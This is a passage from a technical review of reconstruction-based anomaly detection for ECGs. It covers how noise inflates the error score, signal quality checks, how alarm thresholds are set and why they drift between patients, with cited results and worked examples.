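where d is a distance. The first part pulls the output towards the original. The second pushes it away from the disturbed version until the gap is at least α times the size of the disturbance. Suppose the original T wave is 0.3 mV high, the disturbance inverts it to −0.3 mV, and α is 1. A network that copies the inverted wave has a loss of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and one that restores the upright wave has a loss of 0. Training also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on undisturbed signals.

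Yamaç and colleagues prove that a low value of this loss keeps the reconstruction error high, but only for the kinds of disturbance included in training. The result's usefulness for ECGs would therefore depend on whether those disturbances resemble disease, because a network that has learned to remove muscle noise may still copy an ST shift.

They tested the method on the digits 4, 5 and 7, using a code of nine numbers:

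| Training method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.893 |
| Push and pull | 0.897 |
| Push and pull, two stages | 0.909 |
| Two stages, with sparse codes | 0.928 |
| Two stages, with sparse codes and masking | 0.929 |

Push and pull alone added only 0.004. Most of the gain came from training a second autoencoder on the codes of the finished one and penalizing codes with many active numbers. This second stage detected 1s, which the first had copied well. A second stage trained only to copy its input brought no improvement, so the new loss was necessary.

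Push and pull worked much better for detecting damaged photographs, raising the average AUC across 16 tests from 0.504 to 0.929. Training used artificial blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression, but AUC also rose for rain (from 0.440 to 0.946) and underwater images (from 0.295 to 0.967), which were absent from training. This is the best evidence that made-up anomalies can raise the error on other kinds of damage. However, the model also reconstructed clean photographs less accurately, with roughly 90 times the squared error of the plain autoencoder.

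Evidence on heart data is limited. On Arrhythmia, a table of measurements from ECGs and patient records, push and pull achieved an F1 score of 67.7%, or 70.8% with a second stage. The best earlier method achieved 60.0%. The spread over ten runs was almost six points. Yamaç and colleagues used labelled anomalies to choose which version of each network to keep, so the results are not fully unsupervised.

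In their experiment on ECG waveforms, they trained the network without labels, froze the encoder, and then trained a linear classifier to diagnose disease from the codes. Adding the second stage raised the AUC from 0.897 to 0.914 on PTB-XL's broad disease groups and from 0.953 to 0.962 on CPSC 2018. The codes therefore contain diagnostic information, but the experiment doesn't test whether diseased ECGs have higher reconstruction errors, because the classifier learns from disease labels and never uses the error.

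### Filling in hidden parts

An autoencoder can copy an inverted T wave that is in its input. If the detector hides the T wave, the network has to predict it from the rest of the recording. A network trained on healthy ECGs may predict an upright wave of 0.3 mV, and if the real wave is −0.3 mV, the error at the peak is 0.6 mV. For any signal, the prediction can't depend on the hidden part, so the error keeps growing as that part becomes more abnormal. This requires the detector to hide parts of the recording when it computes the score, as well as during training.

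Masking one beat helps little if the visible beats have the same abnormality. The network may infer an inverted T wave from nine other inverted T waves. Masking should therefore work better for a single premature beat than for hypertrophy or an old infarction, which alter every beat. The network can also still reconstruct simple signals, since the missing part of a flat line is easy to predict. A healthy event that the network can't predict, such as a sudden change in heart rate, will have a high error.

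Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test in *Anomaly Detection in Electrocardiograms*. They trained on 346,353 normal ECGs recorded at a hospital up to 2020 and tested on 132,450 ECGs from 2021, half of them abnormal. Their network receives a whole recording with scattered gaps and one of its heartbeats with a continuous gap, and it restores both after an attention module combines their information. The network gets the rhythm from the whole recording and the detailed shape from the single beat.

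For the more common abnormalities, they added the components one at a time:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole recording, no masking | 0.781 |
| With masking | 0.882 |
| With the single heartbeat added | 0.907 |
| Complete model | 0.914 |

The complete model also restores the signal from its smoothed trend and learns to predict age, sex and measurements such as heart rate. Its AUC for the rarest third of the abnormality types was 0.896, so its performance didn't depend on the abnormality being common. Masking produced most of the improvement, which agrees with their smaller study on PTB-XL. The complete model would still raise many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 90% of abnormal ECGs, 75.6% of the flagged recordings are abnormal, which means that with equal numbers of normal and abnormal ECGs, it flags 29% of the normal ones.

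*EB-GAME* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies masking to single beats. It turns each beat into a small grey image, divides the image into patches, and hides whole columns of patches, each of which covers a stretch of time. The network restores the columns while a discriminator learns to tell real patches from restored ones. The AUC on MIT-BIH was 0.97, compared with the 0.94 the paper lists for BeatGAN. The paper reports no version without masking, so the gain may come from the new network design. It also doesn't describe keeping training and test patients separate, so its result is weaker evidence about masking than Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

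Masking doesn't always help. In the digit experiment by Yamaç and colleagues, adding it to an ordinary autoencoder lowered the AUC from 0.893 to 0.881. It can also take a lot of computation, because the detector has to hide different parts in turn to check a whole recording, as in the version Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models hide the signal under noise instead of cutting parts out. To score a recording x, the detector first mixes it with random noise ε:

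x_noisy = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the recording x remains after noise is added. A network trained on healthy recordings then estimates the noise and removes it in many small steps. The score is the difference between the result and x. Ideally, the noise hides the abnormality and the network replaces it with a healthy waveform.

The value of a determines how much of the recording the network can copy. If a is close to 1, nearly all of the recording survives the noise, including any abnormality, and the network can reproduce both. If a is close to 0, the network produces a healthy ECG unrelated to the patient, so even healthy people get large errors. The method therefore limits copying only to the extent that the noise destroys the evidence of the abnormality.

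White noise, the usual choice, hides slow changes poorly. Its values at different samples are independent, so they largely cancel when the network combines neighbouring samples. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 mV. It easily hides a one-sample spike of 0.1 mV. But an 80-millisecond ST segment covers 40 samples at 500 Hz, and the average of the noise over 40 samples has a standard deviation of only 0.2 / √40 = 0.03 mV. A 0.1 mV shift of the whole segment is three times as large, so the network can still detect and restore it. If the same shift occurs in ten beats, averaging over all 400 samples reduces the noise to 0.01 mV.

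Stronger white noise, at about 0.1 × √40 = 0.6 mV, would hide the shift in a single beat. It would also hide a healthy P wave, which is similar to the shift in height and duration, so the network would have to generate one. The generated wave might differ in timing or shape from the patient's own P wave, which would raise the reconstruction error of a healthy recording.

Slowly varying noise should work better. If it stays nearly constant over 80 milliseconds, averaging doesn't remove it, so about 0.1 mV would be enough to obscure the ST shift while leaving the sharp edges of the QRS complex visible. Repeating Ibrahim and colleagues' infarction test with slow noise of the same total power would show whether white noise caused their diffusion model's poor result.

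## Why can noise score higher than disease?

An autoencoder can compress a recording into a short code only because the recording has regularities. Random noise has none, so nearly all of it ends up in the reconstruction error. A disease often changes only a small part of the signal, and the network may reconstruct some of that change. This probably explains why the autoencoder that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.99 for severe noise but 0.59 for infarction.

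### How much error white noise adds

Take a linear model that projects a recording of n samples onto d directions with the matrix P = WWᵀ. Suppose the recording is x = s + e, where s is the clean signal and e is white noise, a separate random value at every sample with mean zero and variance v. The part that the model fails to rebuild is

x − x̂ = (I − P)s + (I − P)e

The matrix I − P keeps only the n − d directions that the model discards. White noise has the same variance v along every direction, and its products with the signal average out to zero, so the expected summed squared error is

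‖(I − P)s‖² + (n − d) × v

*Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) derives that the noise passing into the reconstruction of a single recording is d × v, where d is how many numbers the code contains and v is the noise variance per sample. With 512 samples and a code of 32 numbers, the model copies about 6% of the noise and leaves 94% in the error.

Adding white noise to the training data doesn't change this. *High-probability bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA* (2019) gives the smallest average error a linear model can reach as the sum of the variances along the directions it discards. White noise raises the variance along every direction by v, so the ranking of the directions stays the same. The model therefore keeps the same directions, and its error still rises by (n − d) × v.

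Suppose a disease adds a change *a* to a signal that the model otherwise rebuilds well. The error rises by ‖(I − P)*a*‖², which is at most ‖*a*‖² and is zero if the model can rebuild the whole change.

An invented but realistic example shows how unequal the two terms can be. A ten-second window has 512 samples and ten beats, and the ST segment in every beat is 0.1 mV too high for 80 milliseconds. That affects about 41 samples, so the disease adds at most 41 × 0.1² = 0.41 mV². White noise with an RMS amplitude of 0.1 mV has v = 0.01 and adds 480 × 0.01 = 4.8 mV², almost twelve times as much. Noise of √(0.41 / 480) ≈ 0.03 mV would add as much as the disease. On standard ECG paper, the ST shift would be one small square high and this noise about a third of a square.

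A higher sampling rate doesn't help if the noise amplitude stays the same, because the disease and noise terms grow together. With 5,000 samples, the disease adds at most 4 mV² to the error, while the 0.1 mV noise adds about 50 mV². At the original rate, doubling the code to 64 numbers lowers the noise term only from 4.8 to 4.5 mV², and the larger code may also reconstruct more of the disease.

If every recording had the same noise level, the noise term would be nearly constant. Its standard deviation would be v × √(2(n − d)), or 0.31 mV² in the example, so the diseased recording would still stand out slightly. But noise levels differ between recordings. A healthy recording with 0.08 mV of noise has a noise term of 3.1 mV², and one with 0.12 mV has a noise term of 6.9 mV². The difference between the two is nine times the effect of the disease.

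*ARES* (2022) describes the statistical assumption behind this problem. If errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance for every input, ranking recordings by squared error is the same as ranking them by how improbable their errors are. A noisy recording from a healthy person violates that assumption, so its errors look improbable.

The formula holds only approximately for nonlinear networks. If the code has d numbers, the decoder's outputs form a curved surface with at most d dimensions, and a small piece of that surface is nearly flat. If the network maps a recording to a nearby point on the surface, most of the weak noise in the recording remains in the error.

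### Real noise

Most noise in an ECG isn't white. The table gives the squared error that several disturbances would add to the same 512-sample window if the model rebuilt none of them. The sizes are again only illustrative.

| Disturbance | Added squared error |
|---|---|
| ST elevation of 0.1 mV in ten beats | 0.41 mV² |
| Mains hum with an amplitude of 0.1 mV | 2.6 mV² |
| Muscle noise of 0.1 mV root-mean-square | 5.1 mV² |
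| One electrode jump of 1 mV for 0.2 seconds | 10 mV² |
| Baseline wander with an amplitude of 0.3 mV | 23 mV² |

Muscle noise is the type of noise closest to white noise, and a model can reconstruct little of it. But preprocessing can remove some of it. A ten-second window of 512 samples can't represent frequencies above about 26 Hz, so resampling with a proper low-pass filter removes the faster part of the muscle noise before the network receives the signal.

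Baseline wander could add the most error, but it is also easy to compress. *Electrocardiogram Quality Assessment with Autoencoder* (Garus, Pabian and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to breathing, movement and electrical charge on the electrodes. Ten seconds of signal below 0.5 Hz takes only about 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10 numbers to describe. A network trained on recordings with wander can learn to reconstruct it, in which case the score barely changes. A network trained only on filtered recordings may leave most of it in the error.

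Mains hum is simpler still, because amplitude and phase completely describe a steady hum. A network can rebuild hum if the training data contained it. Otherwise hum raises the score, as it did for one of Cisotto and colleagues' EEG subjects. Resampling without a low-pass filter creates another problem, because at 51.2 samples per second a 50 Hz hum becomes a 1.2 Hz wave, about the rate of a heartbeat.

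Electrode motion can raise or lower the score because it can resemble a beat. In one example from Garus and colleagues, the autoencoder reconstructed a sudden drop in the signal as a malformed QRS complex, which matched the input poorly and produced a high error. The autoencoder might have reproduced an artifact that looked more like a real beat almost exactly, and a beat-counting program would then have counted it. A detached electrode may also lower the score, since autoencoders reconstruct flat lines well.

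EEG detectors face the same imbalance, because a blink is often larger than the brain activity of interest.

### Using the error to measure signal quality

Sensitivity to noise is useful when the goal is to find bad recordings. Garus and colleagues trained autoencoders on 0.8-second segments of ECG from five fairly clean databases. They used labelled segments from a 2011 PhysioNet competition to set a threshold and test the models. The best model scored 0.933 on normalized F1, which corrects for the rarity of bad segments. Its ordinary F1 was lower, at 0.735, because fewer than 15% of the segments were bad and even a modest false positive rate produced many false alarms.

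That model had a code of 150 numbers for an input of 100 samples. The linear formula predicts no error on noise for such a model, and Garus and colleagues also expected it to copy everything. It may have failed to copy noise because it had trained almost entirely on clean beats. A model with five active numbers in its code did about equally well (0.932), so the size of the code mattered little here.

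Their comparison with older methods is less convincing. A random forest had a normalized F1 of 0.723 with handmade features such as the share of flat signal and the power in several frequency bands. But the competition entry that inspired it also compared leads with one another, which isn't possible with short pieces from a single lead.

Results on BUT QDB vary widely. Dua, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Noisy Electrocardiogram Signals without Explicit Noise Labels*, trained a small convolutional autoencoder on the database's clean signals. Its reconstruction error had an AUC of 0.844 for detecting signals unfit for analysis and 0.733 for detecting those in which only the QRS complexes were reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues got a much higher AUC for unusable signals on the same database, but they searched for the best network design and counted moderately noisy signals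 as acceptable.

Dua and colleagues got better results by ignoring the decoder. They clustered the codes of clean signals and measured the Mahalanobis distance from a new code to the nearest cluster. Averaged over several numbers of clusters, this score had an AUC of 0.958 for unusable signals and 0.778 for moderately noisy ones. On a private collection from 2,927 people, it did about as well as reconstruction error for unusable signals (0.803 against 0.800). Data from the same source could appear in both the training and test sets, so all these figures may be too high.

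Fan, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Global-key region collaborative noise-aware for electrocardiogram signal quality assessment*, got much weaker results from a plain autoencoder. They counted both moderate and severe noise as faults. The F1 scores were 0.70 on BUT QDB, 0.40 on Icentia11K (recordings from a chest-worn monitor), 0.56 on EHOQA and 0.42 on EAWQA. The last two are their own collections. Flagging every signal would have scored about 0.65, 0.29, 0.57 and 0.51, so the autoencoder did no better than that on EHOQA and EAWQA. Reconstruction error seems good at finding severe noise but much less dependable when the noise is milder.

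### A diffusion model as a noise meter

Han, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*, use reconstruction error to measure how much noise a recording contains, rather than to give a yes-or-no classification. They converted each ten-second lead into an image with 32 frequency bands between 0.5 and 40 Hz and 256 time points. They then trained a diffusion model on about 210,000 PTB-XL leads without noise labels, including leads from people with heart disease.

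As with other diffusion detectors, the score is the error left after adding noise and removing it. The final version works on a compressed code of the image and needs only three denoising steps. It gives the error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, which is lower when the error is larger.

To evaluate the score, Han and colleagues scaled its values to a standard deviation of one and measured the Wasserstein distance between the values for clean and noisy signals. A larger distance means better separation. They preferred this measure because annotators label borderline signals inconsistently. The distance averaged 1.308 over five tests, compared with 0.884 for the next-best method, a supervised neural network.

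| Test | Diffusion model | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, static noise (throughout the recording) | 0.857 | 0.127 |
| PTB-XL, burst noise | 0.724 | 0.226 |
| BUT QDB, moderate noise | 1.271 | 0.477 |
| BUT QDB, severe noise | 2.221 | 2.313 |
| 2011 PhysioNet competition | 1.467 | 1.277 |

The diffusion model's lead comes mainly from the milder kinds of noise. However, the distance doesn't show how many clean recordings a given threshold would reject. It also depends on the same labels that Han and colleagues distrust, because the labels determine which group each signal belongs to.

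Three of the collections Han and colleagues used were new to the model. On BUT QDB, the scores followed the experts' three quality classes, with little overlap between the best and the worst. On the Noise Stress Test recordings, clean and noisy stretches separated clearly when the noise was strongest and less clearly as it weakened. On the 2011 competition data, the scores of clean and noisy leads overlapped substantially. The team inspected examples from the overlap and judged them about equally noisy, which would point to faulty labels.

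They had found similar errors in the PTB-XL labels, including noisy leads without a noise label. Instead of correcting the labels, they ranked the supposedly clean leads by PSNR and retrained on those that two versions of the model both placed near the top. This made the compressed version much better at detecting static noise but hardly changed the version that works on full images.

This score is an average over the whole recording, so it dilutes short disturbances. In one example, the PSNR was 26.4 for the whole segment but 22.1 for the noisy part, so the squared error in the noisy part was about 2.7 times the segment's average.

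### Checking the quality first

The simplest way to avoid mistaking noise for disease is to remove noisy recordings before the disease detector scores them. The noise check can be very simple. *Energy-Efficient Real-Time Heart Monitoring on Edge-Fog-Cloud Internet-of-Medical-Things* (2021) describes earlier work that detects abrupt changes, missing signal and high-frequency noise without needing to find the QRS complexes.

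A coarse noise check isn't enough for small abnormalities. In the ST example, the noise would have to stay below about 0.03 mV to add less error than the disease. A check that accepts every recording with reliable QRS complexes lets through far more noise than that. It would reduce the disease detector's false alarms, but the scores of the accepted recordings would still depend heavily on noise.

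Quality checks also have weaknesses. *Fusing depth local dual-view features and dual-input transformer framework* describes the usual quality indicators as disappointing on motion artifacts, which are common in wearable recordings. In *Evaluating ECG Signal Quality Assessment Methods on Real-World Wearable Data*, Tabassum, Mummidi and colleagues warn that researchers developed many of these checks on curated datasets that may not resemble recordings from everyday use.

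### Looking at where the error falls

A detector can also keep the noisy recording but count only part of the error. If it scores just the 41 ST samples in the example, the disease still adds 0.41 mV², while the noise adds 41 × 0.01 = 0.41 mV². The ratio of noise error to disease error falls from 12:1 to about 1:1.

Averaging the errors before squaring them works even better. The ST shift still averages 0.1 mV, while white noise largely cancels. The standard deviation of the averaged noise is 0.1 / √41 = 0.016 mV, about one sixth of the ST shift. But this method requires choosing the ST segment in advance and locating it in a noisy signal.

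Han and colleagues left out frequencies below 0.5 Hz, and their models then barely reacted to baseline drift. The best Wasserstein distance for drift in any configuration was 0.357, compared with 0.985 for static noise. A disease detector could deliberately leave out the same frequencies to ignore drift, but it would also lose part of any ST shift, as happens with filtering during preprocessing. Muscle noise is easier to separate from an ST shift because most of it is at much higher frequencies.

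The shape of the error may also help. Garus and colleagues added a penalty to the score when the error at one sample differs from the median of its neighbours. This raised the normalized F1 of their model with five active code numbers from 0.905 to 0.932. A disease detector would instead need to give less weight to errors that jump from sample to sample, but their experiment covered only noise. A more general approach, weighting each error by its expected size, gave Jiang and colleagues only a small gain in disease detection.

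### Training the network to remove noise

Fan and colleagues trained a network to keep disease and remove noise. They took good-quality ECGs, some of them with abnormal rhythms such as atrial fibrillation, and added artificial noise. The network received both the clean signal xₙ and its noisy copy xₐ, and had to return the clean one in both cases:

loss = ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖² + ‖x̂ₐ − xₙ‖²

If this works, the difference between input and output is an estimate of the noise. But as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, the difference also contains the network's mistakes, normal variation and traces of abnormal rhythms. Their method, NA-SQA, therefore gives both the original signal and the difference to a classifier trained to recognize the artificial noise, rather than using the size of the difference as the score.

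The table gives F1 scores. The U-Net is an autoencoder with skip connections, trained only to copy clean signals. NA-SQA uses the same type of network.

| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | U-Net | NA-SQA, original signal only | NA-SQA, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUT QDB | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Icentia11K | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| EHOQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| EAWQA | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

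Compared with the U-Net, the fairer baseline, NA-SQA gained 16 to 19 points on the two private collections but only 1 point on Icentia11K. Much of the gain on the private collections came from recognizing artificial noise in the original signal, without using the reconstruction. Adding the difference signal brought another 1 to 6 points.

Artificial noise also helped Deep SVDD, a detector that does not reconstruct its input. A version trained with artificial noise had an F1 of 0.91 on BUT QDB, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary version. Training with real noisy recordings instead gave 0.90, so artificial noise was an adequate substitute on this dataset.

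Fan and colleagues ended training when the F1 score stopped improving, which requires labelled noisy recordings. They don't say whether they kept each person's recordings in one subset, and BUT QDB has only 15 people. They also don't report a separate false positive rate for clean recordings with abnormal rhythms, which would show whether NA-SQA separates noise from disease.

Denoising alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. Garus and colleagues trained two autoencoders to remove artificial noise, and both were almost three points worse at finding bad signals than their plain autoencoder. The models also differed in code size and preprocessing, so denoising may not have caused the difference.

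One could detect disease using two networks in sequence. A denoiser D, trained on clean ECGs from both healthy and diseased patients, would remove the noise from a recording x, and an autoencoder A, trained only on healthy ECGs, would then reconstruct the result. The size of x − D(x) would measure noise, and the size of D(x) − A(D(x)) would measure disease. The design would fail wherever the denoiser removes signs of disease along with the noise, so it would need testing on diseases absent from the denoiser's training data.

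### Comparing leads and measuring movement

In recordings with several leads, comparing the leads can also help identify noise. Lead I is the voltage at the left arm minus that at the right arm, lead II is the left leg minus the right arm, and lead III is the left leg minus the left arm. If the left-arm electrode moves and its voltage jumps by 0.5 mV, lead I rises by 0.5 mV, lead III falls by 0.5 mV and lead II doesn't change. This pattern can't normally come from a heartbeat, because a heartbeat also changes the voltage at the other electrodes.

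Garus and colleagues list earlier quality checks that use correlations between leads, or reconstruct each lead from the others and compare the result with the recording. These checks are less decisive for disease, because an infarction may affect only the leads that face the damaged part of the heart. They also cannot be used with a single-lead monitor.

Other body signals recorded at the same time can confirm that a beat is real. *Robust heartbeat detection using multimodal recordings and ECG quality assessment* (2021) looks for a matching beat within 100 milliseconds in another signal and examines the ECG's quality more closely if any beat in the window has no match. This can expose an artifact that looks like a beat, but it doesn't show whether the ST segment of a confirmed beat is abnormal or merely noisy.

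Ibrahim and colleagues' tests with added noise would be a poor way to evaluate agreement between leads. They reused two channels of recorded electrode noise across all twelve leads, scaling the noise separately for each lead, so it doesn't follow the pattern of one loose electrode.

An accelerometer measures movement directly, and BUT QDB includes accelerometer data from the same device as the ECG. A large reconstruction error during a sudden movement is more likely to come from an artifact than the same error in someone lying still. But Dua, Han, Fan, Ibrahim and their colleagues used only the ECG, so their results don't show how much adding accelerometer data would help. An accelerometer can't detect mains hum or a dry electrode. Discarding every recording made during movement would also discard abnormalities that appear only during exercise.

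### When the filter removes the disease

A noise filter can also discard recordings from the patients the detector is meant to find. In Han and colleagues' data, noisy recordings had the lowest PSNR, but clean recordings with heart abnormalities also had lower PSNR than clean normal ones. A strict PSNR threshold would therefore reject clean recordings from sick people more often than clean recordings from healthy people.

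The same bias can enter through the training data. Han and colleagues warn that keeping only the leads with the highest PSNR could bias the model towards healthier people. A model trained on fewer diseased ECGs would probably reconstruct disease less accurately and misclassify it as noise more often. If researchers then used that model to select the next training set, they would exclude even more diseased ECGs.

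Han and colleagues tested the score's clinical value with a classifier that distinguishes atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm. The classifier was less accurate on recordings with low PSNR, which they attribute to poor signal quality. But if atrial fibrillation itself lowers PSNR, the low-PSNR group also contains a higher proportion of atrial fibrillation recordings, which could affect accuracy too. Comparing clean and noisy recordings of the same rhythm would separate the effect of signal quality from that of rhythm.

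The danger of mistaking disease for noise is greatest for rhythms that look disordered. Fan and colleagues note that older quality checks often perform poorly in atrial fibrillation, ventricular flutter and ventricular tachycardia, and the last two can be fatal within minutes. A check that discards such a recording as noise could suppress an urgent alarm. Anyone who puts a quality check before a disease detector should therefore measure how often it rejects clean recordings for each diagnosis, and a rejection should prompt someone to look at the patient and the electrodes.

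## How is the alarm threshold set, and why does it stop being right?

A monitor needs a threshold to raise an alarm, but most of the results so far are AUCs, which are calculated across all thresholds. A detector with a respectable AUC can still flag nearly every healthy beat from some patients.

### Thresholds from normal recordings alone

The simplest rule sets the threshold one standard deviation above the mean error on the normal training recordings. Oluwasanmi, Aftab and colleagues (2021) used it in *Attention Autoencoder for Generative Latent Representational Learning in Anomaly Detection*, for an autoencoder with an attention layer and a code of eight numbers. The model was 97.2% accurate on ECG5000, whose 5,000 heartbeats all come from one 20-hour recording. Because the training and test beats come from the same person, we can't tell whether the threshold would suit anyone else.

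Shan and colleagues applied the same rule to two datasets and got a threshold of 0.025 on MIT-BIH and 0.01 on their hospital's recordings, even though the network design and beat scaling were the same. A threshold is therefore specific to one trained network and its data, and a value copied from a paper is meaningless for another detector.

The threshold can instead be set at a percentile of the errors on normal validation recordings, which requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. *Wind Turbine Fault Detection Through Autoencoder-Based Neural Network and FMSA* uses the 99.7th percentile because its errors did not follow a Gaussian distribution. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of new normal recordings only if these resemble the validation set.

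The 95th percentile is also one of four threshold rules in *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals*. Two of the others maximize the F1 score or Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Both require anomalies to compute, but Garreta Basora and Mulayim say their validation set contained only normal ECGs. They don't state which rule produced their published results. If half of the CPSC test recordings were abnormal, their best model flagged 28% of the healthy ones, whereas a 95th-percentile threshold flags only 5% of the validation recordings. Either they used a different rule, or the 95th-percentile threshold was too low for the healthy CPSC recordings.

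The 2023 version of BeatGAN uses extreme value theory, which describes the rare, large values in a dataset. Liu and colleagues start from a provisional threshold t and fit a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the normal scores above it. The final threshold is

z = t + (w/γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)

where n is the number of normal scores and N is the number above t. The fit supplies w, the width of the tail, and γ, which is larger when extreme values are more common. The user chooses q, the share of normal scores that may exceed the final threshold. Suppose there are 10,000 normal scores, 200 of them are above t = 0.10, and the fit gives w = 0.02 and γ = 0.1. For q = 0.001, the ratio q × n / N is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.17. The curve has extended the tail to a level that only ten normal scores in 10,000 should reach.

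For MIT-BIH, Liu and colleagues put t at the 98th percentile and set q to 0.04. Only 2% of the scores lie above the 98th percentile, so a threshold that 4% may exceed has to lie below t. In the example above, it would be 0.087. The fitted curve describes only scores above t, but these settings extend it below t. The resulting threshold still gave a better F1 than the mean plus three standard deviations, and its F1 was only slightly below the best possible. For the water-treatment data they set q to 0.1, and they give no reason for either value of q.

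### Thresholds from labelled anomalies

Nawaz and Ahmed (2022), in *Cloud-based healthcare framework for real-time anomaly detection and classification*, chose a threshold by comparing histograms of reconstruction error on normal and abnormal ECG segments. About 98% of the normal errors were below 0.05 and the abnormal errors began at about 0.07, so they set the threshold at 0.068. They then report 98% accuracy at a threshold of 0.02 without explaining the change. Their normal segments come from one PhysioNet database and the abnormal ones from two others, so part of the gap between the histograms may reflect differences in how the segments were recorded.

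*FADE* searches about a million candidate percentiles for the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on 20% of the labelled normal and abnormal samples, then tests it on the remaining 80%. Keeping the two parts separate is sound, but the rule needs labelled arrhythmias. The threshold also depends on the proportion of abnormal samples. If 1% of the recordings are abnormal, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate, so the rule may set a threshold that almost no recording exceeds.

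Other researchers choose the threshold on the test set itself. Liu and colleagues tried every possible threshold on their test data and reported the highest F1, which they call "Best F1". This can be useful for comparing models, but no hospital could set an alarm this way, because it requires labels showing which recordings are abnormal, and a live monitor has none.

Tuning the threshold on test data also hides the most important problem in practice, which is that errors can shift between training and test patients. If the test patients have higher errors, the best threshold for the test data is higher too, and the published F1 does not reveal the shift. The energy comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues has the same weakness because they chose each method's operating point at its peak test accuracy.

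### What a threshold costs in a day

If the errors on normal windows follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them exceed the mean plus one standard deviation. A day contains 8,640 ten-second windows, so a monitor with its threshold set at that level would raise about 1,370 false alarms a day on a healthy person.

Raising the threshold helps less than it would if reconstruction errors were normally distributed, because they are usually skewed. Most recordings have small errors and a few have very large ones. Shan and colleagues report an error of 0.0063 ± 0.0098 on normal data. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put about a quarter of the errors below zero, but a squared error cannot be negative. The table compares the normal distribution with an exponential one, a simple skewed distribution whose mean equals its standard deviation.

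| Threshold | False alarms a day, normal distribution | False alarms a day, exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 1,371 | 1,169 |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 197 | 430 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 12 | 158 |

Skew slightly lowers the number of false alarms when the threshold is set at one standard deviation, but raises it thirteenfold at three. A three-standard-deviation threshold chosen to give about a dozen false alarms a day would therefore give about 150.

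The share of alarms that are real depends on how common the abnormality is. Suppose 1% of windows are abnormal, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of 10,000 windows, 100 are abnormal and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal windows, so only 80 of the 575 alarms, about one in seven, are real. If only one window in a thousand is abnormal, only about one in 63 of the same detector's alarms is real. For half of the alarms to be real when 1% of windows are abnormal, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

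Hospitals already deal with ratios like these. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* reports that 88.8% of 12,671 arrhythmia alarms checked from conventional intensive care monitors were false. The share varied from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for ventricular bradycardia (an abnormally slow rhythm from the ventricles). Intensive care units have staff near the bed, but alarms from implanted heart monitors are sent elsewhere for review, and *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography* cites an estimate of 30 to 45 minutes to review one false transmission. Even at one minute each, the roughly 430 false alarms a day in the 1% example would take more than seven hours to review. Merging neighbouring windows into one alarm would reduce the number by an amount that depends on whether the errors cluster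 in time.

### Why normal errors move

Training lowers the error on the training recordings more than on new patients' recordings, so a threshold computed from the training errors is usually too low for new patients. Suppose errors on normal training recordings have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002, and the threshold is 0.012. If new patients' errors are a fifth higher, their mean equals the threshold, and the detector flags half of their normal recordings instead of 16%.

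Nagarajan and Polachan (2026), in *ArrythML*, show that such errors are spread unevenly across people. They trained a small autoencoder on normal MIT-BIH segments, each running from one R peak to the next, and set the threshold at the mean reconstruction error plus one standard deviation. They then tested it on a microcontroller using more than 95,000 segments from 44 records. Sensitivity was 85% and precision was 55%. Together with the published accuracy of 70%, these figures imply that it flagged about 39% of normal beats.

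Part of the excess over 16% comes from the scoring method. Each beat borders two segments, and a normal beat counted as a false alarm if the detector flagged either one. If the detector flagged 16% of normal segments independently, 29% of normal beats would border at least one flagged segment (1 − 0.84²).

The rest comes largely from particular patients:

| MIT-BIH record | Normal beats | False alarms | Their description of the ECG |
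|---|---|---|---|
| 228 | 1,688 | 1,681 | Resembles ST elevation |
| 213 | 2,641 | 2,484 | Distorted waveform, ST depression |
| 222 | 2,062 | 1,694 | Prominent P wave |
| 121 | 1,861 | 1,316 | Near normal, baseline wander |
| 122 | 2,476 | 1,740 | Near normal, tall P wave |

In record 228, the detector flagged all but seven of the normal beats. Nagarajan and Polachan argue that some of these apparent errors are early or subtle abnormalities that the database labels as normal. That is plausible for record 228, because the MIT-BIH labels cover each beat's type but not its ST segment. It is a weak explanation for record 122, which they call near normal.

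They then removed these five records and two others from the evaluation, along with normal beats next to ventricular ones and markers that aren't heartbeats. Precision rose from 55% to 75%, and the implied false positive rate fell from 39% to 19%. But they chose the records after seeing where the detector failed. A clinic can't exclude patients because the detector fails on them, so the original figures are a better guide to how it would perform there.

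The computer that ran the network made almost no difference. The same rule gave a threshold of 0.0518 on a PC and 0.0517 on the microcontroller. What changes the errors is the signal and how software prepares it:

- **Device.** If an amplifier makes every voltage 10% higher and the network misses the same fraction of each wave, every squared error rises by 21%. Scaling each recording separately removes this effect, but it doesn't remove differences between the filters in two machines.
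- **Sampling rate.** On a 250 Hz device, BeatGAN's 320-sample window would last 1.28 seconds instead of 0.89 and often include part of the next beat, unless the software resampled the signal first.
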